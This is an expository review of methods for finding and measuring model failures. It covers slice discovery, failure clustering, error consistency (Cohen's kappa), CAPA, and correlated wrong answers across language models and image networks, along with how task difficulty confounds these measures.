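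A held-out check tests the suspicious groups on inputs not used in the search. If the analyst draws 50 new inputs for each of the five groups, their error rates should fall back to about 10%. The chance that any of the five reaches 20% again is about 12%. A real slice with an error rate of 30% would reach 20% in 96% of such checks. A real slice with an error rate of exactly 20% would do so only 56% of the time, so an analyst who relies on a small check will also discard some real slices.

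A permutation test needs no new data. The analyst shuffles which inputs are marked as errors and repeats the whole search, including any step that uses errors to form the groups. After a thousand shuffles, the analyst knows how many errors the worst group tends to have by chance. In the example, the worst of the 200 groups would have at least 12 errors in just under half of the shuffles, but at least 15 in only about 1.5% of them. A group with 15 errors would therefore be good evidence that the errors depend on the inputs, even after a search through 200 groups.

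GH-ESD's trend check is another way to filter out chance results. It sorts objects by how well they fit a condition, moves a window along the list, and keeps the condition if errors rise steeply enough in the steepest window. A window can hold as few as five objects, so the steepest rise may still be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues also tried a rank-correlation test, which performed about as well (F1 score 0.78 versus 0.77) and remained stable when they corrected for the number of conditions tested.

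People can describe a real group of errors incorrectly. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 people pictures grouped by Domino and a similar method, and asked them to describe where an object detector did badly. The researchers then found more pictures that fitted each of the 180 descriptions and measured the detector's accuracy on them. People's descriptions were correct more often when they saw these groups than when they saw a random sample of errors.

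However, the number of pictures in a group that fitted a description did not predict whether the description was correct. For example, every picture in a group might show snow, even though the detector does well on most other snowy scenes. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) concludes that slice discovery is useful for suggesting explanations, but that testing one requires checking the model on all the inputs that fit the description. The distractor study described earlier also showed the need to count right answers as well as errors.

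### A quarter of a million slices

The largest search covers image generators, which can produce test cases on demand. *FAILURE ATLAS* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined 758 things, such as a clock or a zebra, with up to two of 437 attributes, such as a colour or a pose. Stable Diffusion 1.5, a generator from 2022, made 25 pictures for each combination, and another model judged whether each one matched the prompt. A combination counted as an error slice if fewer than 80% of its pictures matched. The search found 247,430 error slices among the 439,467 combinations it tested.

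That total does not measure how weak the generator is. SDXL Turbo is more robust and failed on a smaller share of combinations (42.3% compared with 56.3%), but it had more error slices, 439,942. When a combination failed, the program skipped all longer combinations that included it. SDXL Turbo failed less on simple prompts, so it was tested on more than twice as many combinations. Chen and colleagues warn against comparing the totals.

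The 247,430 slices represent fewer separate weaknesses. If a generator cannot draw one attribute, that single fault can produce hundreds of slices because the attribute appears with different objects. The same happens if the judging model misclassifies an attribute, and its judgments matched people's on only 84–86% of attributes.

Chen and colleagues provide better evidence that the failures are organized. To speed up their search, they trained a small network on the results so far and used it to predict which untested combinations would fail. Overall, 44% of the tested combinations with two attributes failed. By following the network's predictions, the program found 10,000 failures in about 12,500 tests, a rate of 80%. The network had not been trained on the combinations it was predicting, so chance groupings in the earlier results would not have helped it.

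### Clusters of language-model failures

*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) searches for a language model's failures and clusters them. The program starts from questions that the model gets wrong and writes new ones, either on different topics or as small variations on earlier questions. Another language model describes each error, and the program groups failures with similar questions and error descriptions.

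Across 12 models, the number of failure clusters rose with the error rate (the correlation was 0.864, where 1 is a perfect straight line). Huang and colleagues conclude that models with higher error rates fail in more diverse ways. But every model was tested on 500 questions, so models with higher error rates also had more failures to cluster. Llama 3.1 8B had about 400 failures and 19 clusters, and DeepSeek V3.2 had about 209 failures and 10 clusters, which is about one cluster for every 21 failures in both cases. The researchers could have separated diversity from quantity by clustering the same number of failures from each model.

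The search can also create clusters. If it finds one failure and then generates several variations on the same question, the resulting errors will be close together regardless of how the model's other errors are distributed. Even so, in the five models for which Huang and colleagues report the share, between 32% and 51% of the failures belonged to no cluster.

Two checks suggest that the clusters are more than arbitrary divisions. Five annotators, shown four failures from one cluster and one from another, picked out the odd one 93% of the time. They could have done this by topic alone, even if the errors within a cluster had different causes. The researchers also varied the clustering program's settings. Pairs of failures that shared a cluster under at least one setting did so under 55–82% of all settings on average, depending on the model.

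In *TRUE*, Yang (2026) tested whether the same failure patterns reappear in different samples. A language model compared wrong solutions with correct ones and named the recurring faults, such as overlooking a constraint. Yang selected five faults for each of six groups of related problems in mathematics, logic and programming, then repeated the procedure on subsets of 5 to 40 problems. To measure the overlap between two lists of faults, Yang divided the number of faults they shared by the number of different faults across both.

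The average overlap was at least 0.59 for every group and subset size. Two lists of five overlap by 0.67 if they share four faults and by 0.43 if they share three, so the lists mostly contained the same faults. The order of importance was less stable, with average correlations between rankings ranging from 0.00 (no relation) to 0.71.

Yang does not report how much overlap to expect by chance, which depends on how many faults the language model chooses from. Two random lists of five faults would overlap by 0.35 on average if there were ten possible faults, and by 0.57 if there were seven. A language model that suggests the same few faults for any algebra problem could therefore produce an overlap close to 0.59 even if the errors had no pattern. Running the procedure on randomly chosen solutions, including correct ones, would show how much of the overlap comes from the language model that names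 the faults.

### Failures within a task

Errors can also gather within a single task. In *CLASHarness*, Lai, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 600 computer tasks in which other agents supplied outdated or contradictory information. Each task had several required checks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 66.7% of the checks. It passed every check in 28.7% of the tasks, compared with the 13.8% expected if its failures had been independent, so its failures were concentrated in fewer tasks than expected by chance.

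Lai and colleagues measured this concentration by calculating how much more likely a second check was to fail once one had failed than if failures were independent. On tasks that take at most nine steps, the ratio was significantly above 1 for 11 of the 15 models, and it reached 2.26 for Kimi K3. On tasks of 12 or more steps, it was between 0.99 and 1.06 for every model, so there was almost no clustering.

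Lai and colleagues explain the result for short tasks as a chain reaction, in which an early mistake causes later ones. The same ratio could arise if some short tasks were harder than others, making all their checks more likely to fail.

Sorting the checks by what they test gives a group that is easier to describe. The models failed 58–72% of the checks on closing actions, such as releasing a shared file or handing over a task, and failed 83–97% of the checks on keeping to time windows. When the researchers sorted the results by kind of conflict instead, they found no significant differences in where models did well. So whether the errors appear to gather in groups depends on how the researchers divide the tests.

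### From clusters to types

The number of clusters depends just as much on how finely a method divides the data. On the object-detection benchmark, the three researchers defined 21 slices, GH-ESD produced 102, and HiBug2 produced 3,666 by combining up to three attributes at a time. At most one of these counts can be the number of failure types. Konforti and colleagues planted two slices in MNIST-Sum, but the scores levelled off only when CB-SLICE divided the errors into five to ten groups.

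Some of the extra groups, which match no known slice, may be real. Konforti and colleagues argue that a known slice such as blond men can contain smaller groups that fail for different reasons. On Waterbirds, their model classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly, so the background alone did not explain its errors. One group consisted of land birds that the model had wrongly marked as medium-sized, a property that belongs almost entirely to water birds in that dataset. However, the researchers checked such groups only by inspecting examples.

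To show that a cluster is a type, researchers would also need evidence that its members share a cause. A concept bottleneck model lets researchers see where an error began. In one MNIST-Sum group, the model misclassified a 3 on the right as a 2 and gave a sum of 5 instead of 6. In another, it identified both ones correctly but got the sum wrong because pairs of ones without the red colour were rare in training. More varied examples of the digit 3 might correct the first error, but not the second.

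## Do different models fail on the same inputs?

A group of errors in one model may come from an accident of that model's training. If separately built models fail on the same inputs, the cause is more likely to be something they share, such as their training data, their design or the inputs themselves. Any two models share some errors by chance, so researchers use a measure that subtracts the overlap expected by chance.

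### Error consistency

Error consistency compares two models on the same inputs and records only whether each answer was right or wrong. The observed agreement, c_obs, is the share of inputs on which both models are right or both are wrong. Let p₁ and p₂ be their accuracies. If their errors were independent, both would be right with probability p₁p₂ and both wrong with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), so the agreement expected by chance is

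c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

The agreement beyond chance is c_obs − c_exp, and it can be at most 1 − c_exp. Error consistency is the first of these divided by the second:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

This is Cohen's kappa, a statistic that psychologists and doctors have long used to measure how much two people agree when they rate the same cases. A kappa of 0 means the two models' errors overlap as much as chance predicts, and 1 means the models are right and wrong on exactly the same inputs. A negative value means they share fewer errors than chance predicts.

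Suppose two models are each 80% accurate on the same 1,000 inputs, so each makes 200 errors. We would expect them to share 40 of these errors by chance (0.2 × 0.2 × 1,000), but suppose they share 120. The table shows the number of inputs for each combination of right and wrong answers, with the number expected by chance in brackets.

| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model A right | 720 (640) | 80 (160) |
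| Model A wrong | 80 (160) | 120 (40) |

The models agree on 84% of the inputs, compared with 68% by chance, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Kappa would be 1 if they shared all 200 errors and −0.25 if they shared none.

### Image networks and people in 2020

Geirhos and colleagues used this measure in *Beyond accuracy* to compare 16 convolutional networks, all trained on ImageNet, with one another and with ten people. The people saw each picture for a fifth of a second, then chose one of 16 categories. The main tests used 160 line drawings, 160 black silhouettes, and the 1,280 pictures from the texture experiment that combine the shape of one object with the surface of another.

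On all three sets, the networks agreed with each other more than people agreed with each other. The highest kappa, 0.793, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which differ in design and have 121 and 18 layers. But the networks barely agreed with people on two of the sets, the line drawings and the pictures with mixed shape and texture. On the mixed pictures, kappa was 0.331 on average between two people and 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50. More accurate networks were no closer to people on these two sets, and AlexNet, a network from 2012, scored 0.080.

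Geirhos and colleagues also tested CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system. Its kappa was 0.066 with people and 0.711 with ResNet-50, so its errors were much more like those of an ordinary image network than like those of people.

The low agreement on the mixed pictures is not surprising, since people usually classify them by shape and these networks by texture. But the networks agreed with people just as little on line drawings, which contain almost no texture. The networks may have agreed with each other so often because they all used convolution, because they had all learned from the same photographs, or because some pictures are harder for any network. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

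### How to read a kappa

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) interprets kappa using a model that copies another's result, right or wrong, on a randomly chosen share of the inputs and answers independently on the rest. If the two models have the same accuracy, kappa equals the share copied. Real models do not copy one another in this way, but in the example above, a kappa of 0.5 would correspond to copying on 500 inputs. The models would share 100 errors on those inputs and 20 by chance on the other 500, for a total of 120.

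Kappa is harder to interpret when the accuracies differ. Suppose a model is right on 95% of pictures and a person on 75%, and their errors overlap as much as possible, so the person misses every picture that the model misses. They still disagree on 20% of the pictures, so kappa is only (0.80 − 0.725) / (1 − 0.725) = 0.27. If the model made no errors, kappa would be 0 whatever the person did. A low kappa may therefore reflect a gap in accuracy rather than a different way of recognizing objects. Klein and colleagues prove that this problem disappears if people are right on exactly half of the pictures. Kappa then equals the share copied from them, whatever the model's accuracy.

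This affects comparisons between people and machines. In the data Klein and colleagues examined, people's accuracies were closer to one another's than to the networks'. That similarity alone tends to give pairs of people a higher kappa.

Kappa is also noisy when the test is small. Klein and colleagues measured the noise with the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new set of inputs at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculates kappa each time. The middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval. For the two models with 80% accuracy, the standard formula for large samples gives an interval of about 0.43 to 0.57 with 1,000 inputs, and about 0.33 to 0.67 with 160, the number of line drawings in the 2020 study. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 inputs, with accuracies of around 75%.

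They then reanalysed a later, larger comparison, in which 52 networks and several people had classified pictures altered in 17 ways, for example by adding noise or inverting the colours. When they ranked the networks by their agreement with people, every network's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours. The same was true of Brain-Score, a public ranking of how closely models resemble the brain and human behaviour, where any of the top ten networks could have been second best. The broader result that people agree with one another more than networks agree with people still held. Many published claims that one network makes more human-like errors than another have much less support.

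### Newer vision models

The gap has since narrowed, in one case without any change to the model. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred the test pictures before showing them to a large network trained on captioned pictures from the web. On the same collection of altered pictures, the network's average kappa with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37, compared with an average of 0.43 between two people.

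When Wolff and colleagues shrank pictures to 64 by 64 pixels for their network, which doesn't generate anything, its kappa reached 0.35. The previous record, 0.31, belonged to Imagen, an image generator that researchers had turned into a classifier. They had suggested that learning to generate pictures, rather than only to label them, made Imagen's errors more like people's, but Imagen also shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels.

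Wolff and colleagues explain the rise in overlap by the limits of human sight. People who see a picture for a fifth of a second take in little fine detail, and blurring removes roughly the same detail for the network. Part of the rise may have a simpler explanation, since blurring also reduced the network's accuracy from 78% to 72%, the same as the human average. Even so, changing the input and measuring how the errors change gives better evidence about their cause than the overlap alone. Some of what looked like a difference in strategy between people and the network was a difference in how much detail each could see.

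Higher accuracy does not by itself make a model agree more with people. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) showed 45 models 80 of the silhouettes from the texture experiment. Thirty-four of the models were more accurate than the ten people whose answers were on record, but only four of those 34 agreed with people at least as well as two people agree with each other on average (0.489). The four were Claude Opus 4.6 (0.589), GPT-5.4 (0.536), GPT-5.5 (0.510) and GPT-5.4 Pro (0.493).

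Later versions were not always closer. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.329 and Opus 4.8 scored 0.389, about the same as some much older image networks. The ranking of the models is uncertain, because 80 pictures is a small fraction of the number Klein and colleagues recommend, and kappa between pairs of people ranged from 0.150 to 0.812.

How closely people agree with each other also depends on how they view the pictures. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, put 960 two-choice questions about pictures to 20 models and to people under four viewing conditions. When people saw the picture for 80 milliseconds and only then read the question, agreement between one person and the majority of the others, measured by kappa, was 0.37. When they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, it was 0.63. The best kappa between a model and the majority of people was about 0.4, which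 would look like human-level agreement in the first condition but not in the second.

Six of the models encode the picture independently of the question. Their errors overlapped most with those of people who had only glimpsed the picture, though Kang and colleagues found that low accuracy was enough to explain this for most of these models. The other 14 process the picture and the question together. The errors of the more accurate ones overlapped most with those of people who had taken their time, and the overlap was greater than the models' accuracy would predict.

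The results also show few weaknesses that many models share and people lack. Of the 518 questions that people answered correctly when they could take their time, only two were missed by at least nine of the 11 strongest models. Individual models missed many more, but not the same ones. The reverse was more common, with each model correctly answering between 32 and 71 questions that most people got wrong, often because the answer depended on a tiny detail in a large picture.

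### The same input but a different wrong answer

Error consistency treats all wrong answers as the same. This loses no information when a question has two options, since only one can be wrong. With four options, two models can both be wrong but choose different answers, and they may have failed for different reasons, such as misreading the question or lacking a fact.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore splits shared failure into two quantities. Joint failure is the share of inputs that both models get wrong, out of those that at least one gets wrong. Error agreement is the share of the inputs both get wrong on which they give the same answer. In the earlier example, at least one model was wrong on 280 inputs and both were wrong on 120, so joint failure is 43%, compared with 11% if the models failed independently. If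 they gave the same wrong answer on 80 of the 120, error agreement is 67%.

How often models fail on the same inputs doesn't determine how often their wrong answers match. Models that guess at hard questions may often fail together but choose different wrong answers, while models that have learned the same false fact may rarely fail together but give the same answer whenever they do.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combine both quantities in a measure called CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement. It also uses the probabilities that a language model gives to the options, rather than only its top choice. Let q₁(o) and q₂(o) be the probabilities that the two models give to option o. For each question, the observed agreement is the sum over all options of

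q₁(o) × q₂(o),

and c_obs is the average of these sums over all the questions. It is the chance that the models would give the same answer if each picked an option at random according to its own probabilities.

For the agreement expected by chance, let m₁ and m₂ be the average probabilities that the models give to the right answer. If every question has k options, then

c_exp = m₁m₂ + (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂) / (k − 1).

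Dividing by k − 1 is necessary because two unrelated models that are both wrong pick the same wrong option only once in k − 1 times. The last step is the same as for error consistency, so CAPA is (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

The next table shows both measures for the two models with 80% accuracy on questions with four options, assuming that each model assigns 100% probability to every answer it chooses.

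| Same wrong option chosen in | Error consistency | CAPA |
|---|---|---|
| All 120 shared errors | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 40 of the 120, as chance predicts | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| None of the 120 | 0.50 | 0.19 |

CAPA stays above zero in the last row because the models are still right on the same inputs more often than chance predicts.

CAPA avoids some misleading results by using probabilities. If one model gives option A 51% and option B 49%, and another gives the reverse, their answers differ, but CAPA treats them almost exactly like two models that both favour A by 51 to 49. However, uncertainty also lowers the score. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 50% on every four-option question and divides the rest equally among the wrong ones. Two identical copies of it have a CAPA of 0, the value for unrelated models. A rise in CAPA can therefore mean that models have become more certain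 as well as more alike.

### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), the largest study of error agreement, Kim, Garg and colleagues used language models' published answers from two leaderboards, Hugging Face's and Stanford University's HELM. Both consist of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. For every pair of models, the researchers counted how often the wrong answers matched on questions that both models got wrong.

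| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Expected if wrong answers were random | 13% | 33% |
| Pairs above the random rate | 100% | 97.5% |

The random rates differ because HELM's questions have three wrong options each, while most on Hugging Face have nine. These figures don't measure how often two models fail on the same question, since they cover only questions that both models got wrong. Kim and colleagues also calculated agreement over all questions that at least one model got wrong and found similar results.

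The random rate is probably too low a baseline. As *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) points out, language models favour certain positions in a list of options, so two models can choose the same wrong answer without making the same mistake about the subject. If both put 60% of their wrong answers in the same position and 20% in each of the other two, they would agree 44% of the time by chance rather than 33%. But for this bias alone to produce the 60% agreement found on HELM, both would have to put about three quarters of their wrong answers in the same position.

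A better check shuffles each model's wrong answers among the questions while preserving the model's habits. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* did this for GPT-4.1 and three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. It found signs of shared errors, and all four models failed on six of the questions. However, the samples were very small, and one comparison, based on only 12 questions, was not statistically significant.

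Models that share a developer or architecture agree more in their errors. Kim and colleagues used a regression to estimate the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. Having the same developer raised error agreement by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on HELM. Having the same architecture added another 7.6 points on Hugging Face, where architecture data was available.

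Some models may be related in ways that are not public. On HELM, one model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, or roughly 3,100, and gave different wrong answers to only about four of them. Kim and colleagues knew of no announced connection between the two. Agreement this close suggests that they are versions of the same model. If so, they should count as one piece of evidence about a shared failure rather than two.

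Pairs of more accurate models also gave the same wrong answer more often, even when the two models had different developers. On Hugging Face, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average did so 5 percentage points more often than two average models. On HELM, the difference was 13.5 points.

Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They took 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard, divided them into five groups by accuracy, and compared each model only with models from other developers in its own group. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy, both overall and within individual subjects. The rise was steeper among models further trained to follow instructions. A few models with a different architecture, called Mamba, were not clearly an exception to the trend.

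Greater certainty could explain some of the rise in CAPA, but not Kim and colleagues' result, because their measure does not use probabilities. Goel and colleagues report the same trend with other similarity measures.

It is less clear that more accurate models share more flaws. Kim and colleagues note that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others. Two weak models that each guess among three wrong options will pick the same one a third of the time. If two better models can both rule out the same absurd option, they will match half the time, and if they can both rule out the same two, they will always match. Their agreement would then come from shared knowledge, and their remaining errors might have different causes.

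The overlap in errors limits what users gain by consulting several models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which failed on a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and made independent errors, a majority would be right on about 98% of questions. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, so the all-wrong rate (the share of inputs that every model in a set gets wrong) was only 1.6%. Most of the shared errors were common to many of the models but not all.

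Studies of numerical judgments have also reported high correlations, but these are harder to interpret. Kim and colleagues had 20 language models rate how well 60 résumés suited 30 jobs, and defined a model's error as its rating minus a person's. On average, the errors of two models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters. Some correlation is automatic when errors are measured against the same standard. If two models gave every applicant 5 out of 10, their errors would be perfectly correlated, because both would differ from the person's ratings by the same amounts.

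Kim and colleagues simulated how such overlap could affect applicants in a job market where each employer interviews the top quarter of candidates. With 20 employers choosing at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so not all of the difference is harmful. In a second simulation, each employer could hire one person. The applicants whom human raters had judged best were most likely to find a job when employers used the latest model from each AI company. Those models shared more errors than a random selection of models did, but they were also more accurate, and in this market the gain in accuracy mattered more.

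## Are shared errors more than shared difficulty?

Two models can err on the same inputs without sharing a flaw. Suppose a third of a test's questions are hard. Two models answer every easy question correctly, and each has an independent 60% chance of getting any hard question wrong. On 1,000 questions, each makes about 200 errors, and they share about 120 (0.6 × 0.6 × 333). The same numbers gave a kappa of 0.5 in the earlier example. Kappa corrects for the models' accuracies but not for differences in difficulty between questions.

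Shared errors could therefore come from the questions rather than the models, in at least four ways.

| Explanation | What it predicts | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Some questions are hard | Models fail together but give different wrong answers, and their errors are independent among equally hard questions | Compare models on questions of similar difficulty |
| Some questions are ambiguous | People disagree about the same questions | Collect many people's answers to each question |
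| Some marked answers are wrong | Models agree on one "wrong" answer, which is actually right | Ask experts to check the answer key |
| One wrong option is tempting | Models agree on one answer, which really is wrong | Ask the question again without the options |

Several models that picked up the same false belief from the same web pages would also give the same wrong answer. When models agree on a wrong answer, there is therefore reason to check the question before attributing the error to the models.

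### Difficulty inferred from the models

Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, raised the objection for image classifiers. They tested 11 very different networks on ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures. All of the networks, or all but one, were right on 46.0% of the pictures and wrong on another 11.5%. Wrong labels accounted for only a small part of the second group. When they removed both groups, kappa fell close to zero for many pairs of networks, and they concluded that most of the agreement came from the pictures.

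Some of that fall is automatic, because the researchers had discarded the pictures on which the networks agreed. With two networks, the same procedure would leave only pictures on which they disagreed.

Experiments with people provided better evidence that the difficulty lies in the pictures. When people were shown one picture that networks always got right and one that they always got wrong, they could tell which was which 81% of the time. In a second experiment, the pictures that defeated the networks more often contained several kinds of object, lacked a clear main object or showed things in an odd way. The networks' average accuracy was 61% on normally presented objects and 34% on very oddly presented ones. Calling the pictures difficult does not fully explain these failures, because oddly presented objects are a describable group of inputs and the networks may well fail on them for a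 common reason.

For language models, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used to show that models often choose the same wrong answer. They added difficulty to the baseline with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives the probability that model j answers question i correctly as

P = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ),

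where θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the question is, and aᵢ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The researchers then measured how far the models' results still moved together after subtracting these probabilities. When they let dᵢ vary between questions, the correlations shrank greatly, and some became slightly negative.

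This seems to support the objection, but the researchers had no independent measure of difficulty. A question counted as hard if many models got it wrong, so a flaw common to all the models would look like difficulty. Jo and colleagues showed the problem with 40 classifiers of one type (random forests) that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. When they estimated difficulty from these 40 alone, the classifiers' errors seemed unrelated. The correlation appeared only after they added classifiers of other types, which tended to get different cases wrong. OpenAI's models showed the same effect on one of the leaderboards.

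Jo and colleagues also proved that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of shared errors. For example, a baseline could include, for every question, a list of the models that will fail on it. These lists predict every result, so no correlation remains, but they don't explain why those models fail together.

Jo and colleagues' most informative result comes from the Hugging Face leaderboard. When they allowed two kinds of ability instead of one, the models fell into two clusters. The clusters more closely matched the models' origins, such as who had contributed them and which family they belonged to, and did not correspond to strengths in different subjects. Jo and colleagues conclude that some of the dependence between models on this leaderboard is real. On the other leaderboard, HELM, the models were too similar for them to tell.

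### Difficulty measured by people

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) avoided the circularity by using people's answers to measure difficulty. Nine language models (including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5) from seven developers answered 1,000 inference questions from MNLI. A hundred people had already answered each question, and their most common answer counted as correct.

The correlation between two models' errors, written φ, averaged 0.391 over all pairs. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into the number of independent models that would carry as much information:

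n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

Kohli estimated that a majority vote of the nine models would be about 94% accurate if their errors were independent. The actual vote was right on 72.0% of the questions, and the best single model on 71.8%. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, but independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

To test whether difficulty explains the shared errors, Kohli sorted the questions into thirds by how much people disagreed on them, then simulated models whose errors were independent within each third. The simulation accounted for only 6.8% of the gap between 94% and 72%, or 13.5% with ten groups instead of three. Shuffling each model's errors within the thirds gave an average φ of 0.060, far below the observed 0.391.

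Ambiguity matters more for the questions that every model missed. Of those 51 questions, 36 were in the third on which people disagreed most. Questions that every model missed made up 10.8% of that third, compared with 1.5% of the third on which people disagreed least. On 22 of the 51, no answer had the support of half the people, so it is debatable whether the models were wrong.

Disagreement among people is also an imperfect measure of difficulty for models, since a question can be clear to people but hard for every model. On the 179 questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent ones. In 26 of the 51 cases where every model was wrong, the models wrongly answered "contradiction", although that was the right answer to only 16.5% of the test questions. This suggests a shared tendency as well as shared difficulty. Asking the models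 to reason step by step did not make them more independent, and φ rose to 0.456.

### Why pairwise correlations are not enough

A user who consults several models needs to know how often they all fail on the same question. If every model is wrong, no vote or selection among their answers can be right, so the all-wrong rate limits the accuracy of any such method. Correlations between pairs of models do not determine this rate.

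Suppose three models, A, B and C, each get half of the questions wrong, and each pair is wrong together on a quarter of the questions, as expected by chance. The table divides the questions into four equal groups and shows two arrangements of errors that fit this description.

| Group of questions | Models that fail, arrangement 1 | Models that fail, arrangement 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A, B and C |
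| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

The all-wrong rate is 0 in arrangement 1 and 1/4 in arrangement 2, and would be 1/8 if all three models were fully independent. Every pairwise correlation is zero in all three cases.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured the all-wrong rate for 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The rate was 5.2% on 330 questions from the mathematics test MATH-500. Chen then predicted a rate of 2.3% from the pairwise correlations, assuming that normally distributed scores, linked only in pairs, decide which models fail.

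The choice of correlation strongly affects such predictions. In a simpler version of the calculation, the predicted rate was 0.16% using the ordinary correlation between right and wrong answers, and the real rate was 32 times that. Chen used a correlation designed for yes-or-no data, which reduced the ratio to about 2.5 in that version.

The 5.2% represents 17 questions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. The prediction of 2.3% corresponds to about eight questions, so the excess is only nine or ten questions. The pool also left out models built specifically for long reasoning, which might have solved some of the 17.

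Chen's explanation is that some questions defeat every model. If a share π of the questions does so, and each of m models independently fails on a share α of the rest, the all-wrong rate is

π + (1 − π)αᵐ.

With π at 5% and α at 20%, two models are both wrong on 8.8% of the questions, and ten models are all wrong on 5.0%. Adding more models cannot push the rate below 5%. Consistent with this, the real and predicted rates in Chen's data matched for two models, but the gap grew with the number of models and reached a factor of about 2.5 for all 67.

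However, every competent model will also miss a question if its marked answer is wrong or if nobody could answer it from the information given. Chen reports no check of the marked answers to the 17 questions, and nine or ten faulty ones could account for the excess. A smaller evaluation on programming problems is less open to this objection, because Chen kept only problems whose published solution passed the tests. All 18 models evaluated failed on the same five of the 63 problems (7.9%).

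### Tempting options and faulty answer keys

Chen also asked the same science questions in two formats. In the multiple-choice format, each question was answered correctly by at least one model. When Chen removed the options and asked for a written answer, all 18 models in that test got the same ten of the 79 questions wrong.

Joint failure increased when the answer options were removed, which suggests that tempting options were not its main cause. The options had made joint failure look rarer because models could guess correctly. If 52 models (the number in the multiple-choice test) guess at random among four options, the chance that all are wrong is about one in three million (0.75⁵²), so lucky guesses can easily keep a question out of the all-wrong count. The size of the increase is uncertain because it depends on how the written answers were marked. Five language models marked them, and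 the number of all-wrong questions was 19 when all five had to mark an answer correct, and three when one was enough.

A multiple-choice question that a large set of models all get wrong is therefore suspicious. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, an early study of such questions, Bradley (2024) examined 37 models' answers to MMLU-Pro, a test with more than 12,000 questions. All 37 models were wrong on 160 of them. Each of these 160 questions had ten options, so if the models had picked wrong options at random, the most popular wrong option would have been chosen by about 23% of the models. The actual share ranged fairly evenly from 23% to 100%.

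On seven of the 160 questions, at least 36 models chose the same wrong option. Six of those seven had a faulty answer key or more than one correct option, and these flaws caused the agreement. Bradley believes that most of the other questions have a single, correctly marked answer.

### Errors in the same direction

Numerical questions allow a stricter test because their errors have a direction. If a question is merely hard, some models should guess too high and others too low. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested this with Fermi problems, which ask for quantities one can only estimate, such as how much coffee people drank at a conference. Fifteen open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters gave 2.51 million answers to 529 questions, and most models answered each question about 350 times.

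The researchers measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate ten times too high has an error of +1. They split the error of each answer into three parts:

error = μ + c + u,

where μ is the model's average error over all questions, c is how much its average error on this question differs from μ, and u is what varies from one answer to the next. For the typical model, c accounted for 90.6% of the variance. The values of u for different answers to the same question were almost unrelated, with correlations between −0.010 and +0.032. Asking a model the same question again therefore gave an independent draw, but from a distribution centred on the wrong number. Averaging 30 answers reduced the error by only 1.7% for the typical model. It would have fallen by 74–79% if the answers had been scattered around the truth.

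Different models were wrong in the same direction. Their average errors per question had a correlation of 0.827. A few questions with enormous or tiny answers inflated this figure, and methods that limit their influence gave 0.64–0.67.

Part of the correlation arises because all 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, as expected from guessing near a typical value when unsure. As with the résumé ratings, this shared tendency can make two models' errors correlate even if they share no belief about the question. But when Fortuna and Bertalanič removed this trend, the correlation was still 0.60–0.69, so most of it must come from something more specific to each question.

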